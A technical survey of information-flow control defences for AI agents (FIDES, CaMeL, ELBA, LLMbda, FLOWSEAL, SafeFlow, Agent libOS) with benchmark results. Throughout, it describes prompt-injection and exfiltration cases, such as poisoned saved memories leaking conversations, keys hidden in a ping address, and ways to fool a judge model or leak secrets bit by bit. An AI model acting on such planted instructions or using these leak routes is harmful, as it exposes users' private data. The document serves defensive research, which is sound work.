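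InjecAgent is a collection of attacks hidden in tool results. Its basic attacks succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time against an ordinary assistant using GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28.7 per cent of the time against one using GPT-4 Turbo. None succeeded against f-secure, but this result was guaranteed because the test labelled every tool result as untrusted, so the planner never received an attack.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planning model write a whole program before anything reads the data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels of its values, while a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. The program can contain branches and loops, so its actions can depend on data that the planning model never reads.

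Branches also bring back implicit flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter is vulnerable to Fenton's program from the 1970s. When the secret is a bank balance, a variable labelled public reveals whether the balance exceeds a threshold, and the interpreter then allows an email that depends on that variable. They found another leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels prompts the model to try again. Whether a policy stopped the last attempt can depend on a secret, so it can leak one bit. One bit matters little, but repeated attempts can extract the whole secret.

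Planning first also gives little protection if the user asks the assistant to follow instructions found in the data, as one AgentDojo task does with a file. In tests with CaMeL's policies switched off, the planning model responded to this task by writing a small interpreter with one command for each tool. An attacker could then operate the tools by putting text in the file.

### Programs that have to pass a type check

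In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the assistant alternate between reading data and planning. Their system, ELBA, uses the programming language Haskell, in which the type of a piece of code limits the effects it can have, such as writing files or using the network. The developer states the type that the model's program must have, and a type checker rejects any program without that type before it runs. The program can call the model again with data it has just read, but the program the model writes in response must obey the same policy or a stricter one.

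ELBA tracks labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library. Each computation has a current label, which becomes more restrictive as the computation reads data, and LIO stops any action that this label forbids. A program can also read untrusted data in a separate inner computation, which returns a sealed value and leaves the outer label unchanged. This resembles FIDES's variables, except that the inner model may use any tools its label allows.

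Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell guarantees for every well-typed program still holds when programs contain calls to a model. The strength of this guarantee depends on the library that defines the types and checks the labels. Unlike in CaMeL, the code that handles retries is part of the same language.

### What AgentDojo can still show

The FIDES researchers tested how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

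| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, no policies | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic loop with policies | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies reduced the number of tasks completed, and using variables recovered part of that loss, except on travel tasks. The policies allowed many travel tasks even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

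Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic loop and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either design, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using newer models.

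| Tasks completed, out of 21 | ELBA, policies | CaMeL, policies | ELBA, no policies | CaMeL, no policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Its lead was similar under attack, where it completed 40 to 52 of 105 runs and CaMeL completed 22 to 30, although ELBA took about three times as long. The systems enforced different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Garby and colleagues cite earlier results in which the same approach completed 8 tasks and CaMeL 7, which suggests that the size of the lead depends heavily on the set-up.

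In the security tests, every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the policies off. This doesn't prove that the models are safe on their own, because even then CaMeL kept its planner away from the data and ELBA read data through separate model calls. But a perfect score with the policies on is no longer evidence that the policies work, since the score is the same with them off. AgentDojo's standard attacks remain useful mainly for measuring how many legitimate tasks a defence prevents.

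A similar problem affects the banking tasks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use. A system that plans before reading resists those attacks even without tracking labels.

To test the policies themselves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacks had already taken control of the model. Whenever one of ELBA's inner models received an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text, so that it carried out the instruction. In 735 runs per model, 16–42 per cent of attacks succeeded without the policies. With the policies, AgentDojo scored 29 runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them and found that none had succeeded. The policies also reduced task completion from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent. This test provides much better evidence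 about the policies because the result no longer depends on whether a particular model can detect a particular attack.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The FIDES researchers prove that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Take one run and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. The condition is:

> for all stores d₁ and d₂ that agree on public data: if a run from d₁ has the effect g, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public data

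In other words, repeating the recorded calls with different secrets must leave the same public data. The repetition doesn't ask whether the assistant would have made the same calls. In this program, the memo is secret and the room calendar is public:

```
memo := read("layoffs.txt")
if memo mentions layoffs then book("Room 1") else book("Room 2")
```

If the memo mentions layoffs, the recorded calls read a file and book Room 1. Repeating them with a different memo books Room 1 again, so the public calendar is the same. The other branch passes in the same way, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. However, it violates noninterference, because anyone who looks at the calendar can tell whether the memo mentions layoffs.

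A tool that copied the memo into a public folder would violate explicit secrecy, because repeating the call with a different memo would publish different text. But the formal definition also misses some direct copies. It keeps the arguments from the recorded run fixed, so if the model copied the memo's text into a public booking, repeating the call with a different memo would still publish the original text. FIDES's label checks do block that copy, so the loop is safer here than its theorem implies.

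The paper uses the weaker property because noninterference would forbid nearly every publicly visible call after the assistant has read a secret. It also assumes that the model is deterministic.

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger theorem than FIDES's for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language whose programs can query a model, keep separate conversations and run code the model writes. Their theorem covers every program in the language, whereas FIDES's covers one particular loop. To track implicit flows, the language labels the program's current position as well as values and conversations.

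The theorem compares the probabilities of the visible results under two different secrets, μ(r) and ν(r). Each set may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or a failed check stops them. The two must be compatible, which amounts to:

> Σᵣ max(μ(r), ν(r)) ≤ 1

The room program fails this test. One memo leads to Room 1 with probability 1 and the other leads to Room 2 with probability 1, so the sum is 2. Now suppose a check stops the run whenever the memo mentions layoffs. The layoffs memo then produces no result, the other memo still leads to Room 2 with probability 1, and the sum is 1. The theorem allows this program, although an observer could learn the secret from the missing booking. If every run finishes, the condition becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

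LLMbda does stop runs in this way, for instance when a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation. As with CaMeL, automatic retries could turn one leaked bit into many. The researchers' agent therefore tests its program in an artificial environment until the program works, and only then runs it once on real data.

The proof is written in Lean and covers the interpreter that actually calls the model. It assumes that the model's replies depend only on the conversation, so it does not cover the influence that users who share a batch can have on each other's replies.

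Despite this stronger guarantee, the agent was at least as useful as CaMeL. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs, compared with 32 for CaMeL without policies and 18 for CaMeL with them. Part of the advantage came from endorsing some untrusted data. Both successful attacks, out of 1,296 attempts, relied on that endorsement.

### What the labels do not record

None of these labels covers what a model learned in training. FIDES treats the model as trusted and public. If a company fine-tuned the model on confidential memos, the model could repeat one in a conversation labelled public, and the program would let the text go to anyone. To prevent this, the developer would have to join the training data's label to the label of every reply, which brings back the problem that separate experts were meant to solve.

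A model can also make a bad decision when its context is trusted. In one banking test, a user asked FIDES to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The model judged a payment suspicious because it was large, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. The policies allowed the change because no untrusted text had entered the context.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. AgentDojo has no labels, so the FIDES researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company can't label fields this way, because it doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. Stored data is especially risky because the record of where it came from can be lost. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's saved memories, which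 would normally count as trusted. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

The developer must also recognise every way data can leave the system. In an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a hidden instruction made it read secret keys and put them in the address of a ping command. The command seemed harmless enough to run without approval, but looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Labelling the keys correctly wouldn't have helped unless the policy also treated ping as a way to send data.

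### Experimental releases

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building assistants, included FIDES label tracking as an experimental option. The example is an assistant that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An attacker files a report telling the assistant to read a file of passwords and post them as a public comment. The program lets the assistant read the file, but then marks the context as private and blocks the comment.

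Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line. Users have to switch it on, and it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server can now label its results, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This would wrongly label a stranger's text as trusted if an employee had pasted it into a private repository.

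The Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive label, if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted instead. That would be safer, but one forgotten label could then block legitimate work, because untrusted text affects the rest of the run once it enters the context. Developers can let a person approve calls that break a policy, but the protection then depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

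## Declassification and endorsement: deciding what may cross

An assistant that pays a bill has to take the amount from the bill, which is untrusted text. One that answers a customer's question about a confidential contract has to reveal part of the contract. Strict label checks forbid both, so a usable system needs exceptions that let it trust the amount (endorsement) and release the answer (declassification). Each exception gives up some of the protection the labels provide, so the system's security depends on how it decides which exceptions to allow.

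### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, classify releases by what information gets out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The "what" has a definition close to noninterference. Let r(m) be the fact about a secret m that the policy allows out, and let P(m) be the program's public output when the public inputs stay fixed. The condition is:

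> for all secrets m and n: if r(m) = r(n), then P(m) = P(n)

Suppose m is a list of salaries and r(m) is their average. Any two lists with the same average must then produce the same output, so the program may print the average but not the highest salary. If r gives the same value for every secret, the condition becomes ordinary noninterference.

Besides limiting what is released, a policy may also need to limit who controls the release, where it happens and when. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can collect all sixteen in four purchases, so the policy also has to cover who controls the choice. A "where" policy confines releases to a particular component or line of code. Without one, a forgotten debugging line could print the average salary and still satisfy the condition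 above. A "when" policy might release a software key only after payment, or limit how fast a secret can leak. A login page needs a rate limit of this kind, because anyone who could guess without limit would eventually find the password.

The same questions apply to endorsement. For example, a program might trust a message only after it has verified the sender's digital signature.

In an ordinary program, r is often a short formula. Nobody can write such a formula for "a summary of the contract that leaves out anything commercially sensitive", so systems built around language models need other ways to decide what may cross.

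### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a requirement about who controls a release: an attacker must not be able to affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program much like this one, in which z is secret and y is public:

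```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Suppose a program uses x to decide whether to declassify a secret z. An attacker who can change x controls whether z is released, and one who can change z, perhaps by having another secret copied into it, controls what is released. If the attacker can change neither, the declassification is robust, although the program still violates noninterference. An attacker who tampers with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches it, so developers only have to check what the program releases when nobody is attacking.

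Controlling who may run the declassify operation is not enough, because an attacker without that permission may be able to steer a program that has it. For example, a stranger might ask for a confidential price list by emailing an assistant that has access to it. If the model reads the email and then decides whether to send the list, the stranger influences the decision to declassify it. A robust version would base that decision only on trusted text, such as the owner's instruction to send the list to a particular address.

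Strict robustness would rule out even a login page, because an untrusted user's guess determines which fact about the password the page reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore let a program endorse particular untrusted values, which may then affect the release.

### Restricting the form of the answer

A system can make a release safer by limiting how much information it can carry. In FIDES, the planner that keeps untrusted text in variables, an isolated model can read a variable and answer a question about it. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, FIDES can force this answer into a fixed format by letting the model generate only text that fits. FIDES also adds the answer's type to the answer's label, and can use the type to decide whether to declassify or endorse the answer.

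An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so one chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits. The limit applies to each answer separately, so 100 such answers can carry up to 200 bits. A sixteen-digit card number holds about 53 bits, so 27 answers would be enough to leak it. A system that relies on this limit therefore has to count the answers, including those from earlier conversations with the same outsider.

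A field with a fixed format can still allow many values. For example, an attacker who can fill in an email address field can name any recipient.

For endorsement, the number of bits is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a company's assistant uses the isolated model to check whether a letter announcing a supplier's new bank account is genuine, and a "yes" sends the next $50,000 payment to that account. A fraudster who wrote the letter needs to control only one bit. The limit on bits restricts how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but it doesn't restrict how harmful the worst one is. A developer should ask whether every option would be acceptable if an attacker picked it. Four tags for sorting mail may meet that standard, but a choice between "pay" and "don't pay" does not.

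Garby and colleagues note that the FIDES evaluation left this exception switched off, so the results don't show how many blocked tasks it would recover. They also object that the exception is hard to audit, because when a value passes a check on account of its small type, nobody can tell from that run whether it was an intended exception or a real leak.

### An explicit operation in the program

In the LLMbda language, a program has to mark each such exception with an operation called endorse. Every label has a trust part and a secrecy part. Given a target label and a value, endorse combines the target's trust part with the secrecy part of the value's own label. It then joins the result with the label of the program's current position, which records the data that determined whether the program reached this line.

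| Value before | Data that determined whether endorse runs | Value after endorsing it as trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, public | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | Trusted, secret |
| Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |

The second row shows that endorsing a secret doesn't make it public. In the third row, the operation has no effect. If an email's contents determine which branch of the program runs, anything the program endorses in that branch stays untrusted, so the email can't make itself trusted.

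In one of the paper's examples, an assistant acknowledges incoming emails, using each email's category as the subject of the reply. A model reads the email in an isolated conversation and proposes a category, which the program maps to one of a few known tags. The program then endorses the tag and sends the reply. Without the endorsement the program would stop, because the mail tool accepts only a trusted subject and body. The email's author may influence which tag appears but can't put their own text in the subject line.

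The mapping to known tags is essential because the basic endorse operation doesn't inspect the value. It would promote a sentence written by the attacker just as it would promote the tag "general". Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that restricts the value to a small set, and another that stops endorsed code from generating code with further endorsements.

The paper's noninterference theorem for secrets holds however a program uses endorse. According to the paper, swapping the two parts of the label would turn endorse into a declassify operation that leaves trust intact. This operation would not be robust in Myers and colleagues' sense, because an untrusted email could determine whether it ran. The result would stay untrusted, but the secret would still become public. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a check that the position label is trusted.

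In the experiments, the planning model wrote the endorsements in a program it finished before the assistant read any real data. An attacker therefore couldn't add one, although the model could add one unwisely. Some tasks require an endorsement. If a user asks the assistant to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, untrusted text has to determine where the money goes, so anyone who has altered the website can redirect the payment.

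On AgentDojo's banking tasks, allowing endorsements raised the number of successful runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. The runs covered only 16 tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. With these two models, no attack succeeded against the researchers' agent, whether or not it could use endorsements. The two successful attacks on it mentioned earlier both occurred with GPT-5.2.

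### Asking another model

A letter or a summary can't be chosen from a fixed set of answers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a September 2026 privacy study, uses a second language model to judge such text. It studies a personal assistant that holds someone's private records, which an outsider tries to extract through ordinary requests.

In the running example, Jane's assistant knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants it. The researchers devised three attacks:

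- Emily shares a page of notes about Mark and asks Jane to fill in her section.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks Jane to delete the wrong ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves standing are the true ones.
- Emily asks by email for a reply of just "completed", while a shared page instructs the assistant to write the details there.

The second attack is an implicit flow, because the secret gets out through the choice of what to delete.

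FLOWSEAL, the study's defence, labels records by owner and runs a program that intercepts every attempt to write or share. The program allows writes to recipients the owner trusts and blocks those to recipients the owner has banned. For any other recipient, it gives a separate judge model only the relevant protected records and the exact text the assistant wants to send. The judge must answer SAFE if the text contains nothing derivable from the records, and BLOCKED otherwise. It doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily's claims of urgency or permission don't reach it unless the assistant copies them into the text.

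The next table compares FLOWSEAL with a long prompt that tells the assistant to verify identities and obtain consent. It shows the percentage of private items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times.

| | Consent prompt | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

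In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7 per cent of items under another model-based defence and none under FLOWSEAL.

The study also states a theorem that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE. The interceptor guarantees that the judge sees every relevant write, but the theorem does not limit how often the judge is wrong. It would hold even for a judge that always answered SAFE, and when the researchers tested one, the shared-notes attack leaked 24.9 per cent of items. With a judge that always answered BLOCKED, the leak was 1.3 per cent, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. Limiting leaks while still completing tasks therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, which the study measured only on its own collection of attacks.

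The judge fails mainly on paraphrases, and it sometimes blocks text that mentions a record without revealing its contents. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several writes that each look harmless. Their threat model excludes prompt injection, although an attacker who controlled the assistant's wording could address instructions to the judge.

Even a correct verdict can reveal information. Suppose Emily gets the assistant to propose writing one possible diagnosis after another on a shared page. If the judge allows wrong guesses as unrelated to the records and blocks the right one, the missing entry reveals the diagnosis. The judge is instructed to block denials as well as confirmations, but it has to recognise that a wrong guess amounts to a denial. When GIF, which measures the influence of each part of a prompt, is used as a filter, a second model makes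 the final decision, so GIF also depends on that model's accuracy.

### Evidence from a model, release by a rule

A system can use a model's understanding of text without letting the model approve a release. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that divide up a task. A model labels sensitive sources and risky actions and quotes the text that supports each label. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has assembled a record of the whole task. It then applies fixed rules that release an action only if the task needs it, its target is authorised and it doesn't complete a forbidden path, such as one from a password file to an outside address. The model's explanations can't remove a label or satisfy these conditions by themselves.

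For example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts a login token from it, and a third drafts an email containing the token. Each step could be legitimate on its own, but the rules block the email because the record connects it to the file.

The defence reduced the attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent across four collections of attacks. The agents still completed 89 to 92 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 94 to 97 per cent without it. When Dai and colleagues also planted text in retrieved documents falsely stating that the release was authorised, the attack success rate rose only to 15.4 per cent, even though the model that gathered the evidence read this text.

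SafeFlow's release rules are fixed, but it relies on a model for many of its labels, and some attacks still succeed because the model can fail to report evidence. If the model doesn't label the configuration file as sensitive, the rules find no forbidden path and may release the email. Rewording the requests with a known jailbreak method raised the attack success rate to 32.3 per cent. FLOWSEAL takes its labels from ownership records but relies on a model to decide what to release. The two systems' tests were too different for their success rates to show which weakness matters more.

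### Approval by a person

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for long-running assistants that does not rely on a model for either step. The system tracks the labels itself and keeps a list of recipients with the most sensitive data each may receive. For some highly sensitive data, the list can require a person to approve each release. Each approval covers one operation by one process and specifies the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the content, the versions of the source files, their labels and a deadline. If the assistant changes a word after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system refuses to send the message.

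Each approval works once and leaves the source's label unchanged, so sending the same file again requires a new approval. If the connection fails and the system can't tell whether the message went out, it treats the approval as used and doesn't retry automatically. This prevents the repeated release that made the credit card policy unsafe.

Approval is also only one of several conditions. It can't give the assistant access it lacks, and permission to reveal a secret doesn't make untrusted data trusted. An optional classifier can object to a request or send it to a person, but it can't supply a missing permission. Zhang does not claim a general noninterference theorem. Untrusted text can still influence what the assistant asks a person to approve, and the release is then robust only if the person notices and refuses.

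People who get too many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. The FIDES paper calls this confirmation fatigue and also warns that an attacker could trick a person into approving. The FLOWSEAL study gives some evidence of how many requests people might get, from a simulation where sharing private records was the right outcome and the owner was instructed to consent when asked. The assistant made an average of 0.71 requests per run with FLOWSEAL and between 0.92 and 1.01 with four other defences. At one request per task, someone who delegated forty such tasks a day would have to answer forty requests.

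FLOWSEAL's lower number is not a clear advantage, because the assistant disclosed only 32.7 per cent of the items it should have shared, compared with 61 to 86 per cent under the other defences. The researchers attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often. The simulated owner also never tired, so the test doesn't measure how carefully a real person would read requests after dozens of them.

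Exact approvals like Agent libOS's increase the number of interruptions, because every changed message needs a new approval. A broader approval, such as permission to send a client anything about one project, would cause fewer interruptions but cover messages nobody had read.

Even a careful reader can miss an implicit flow. In the earlier example, someone who approves the room booking sees nothing confidential in it, although the secret memo about layoffs determined which room the assistant chose. To make an informed decision, that person would need to know that the memo influenced the booking.
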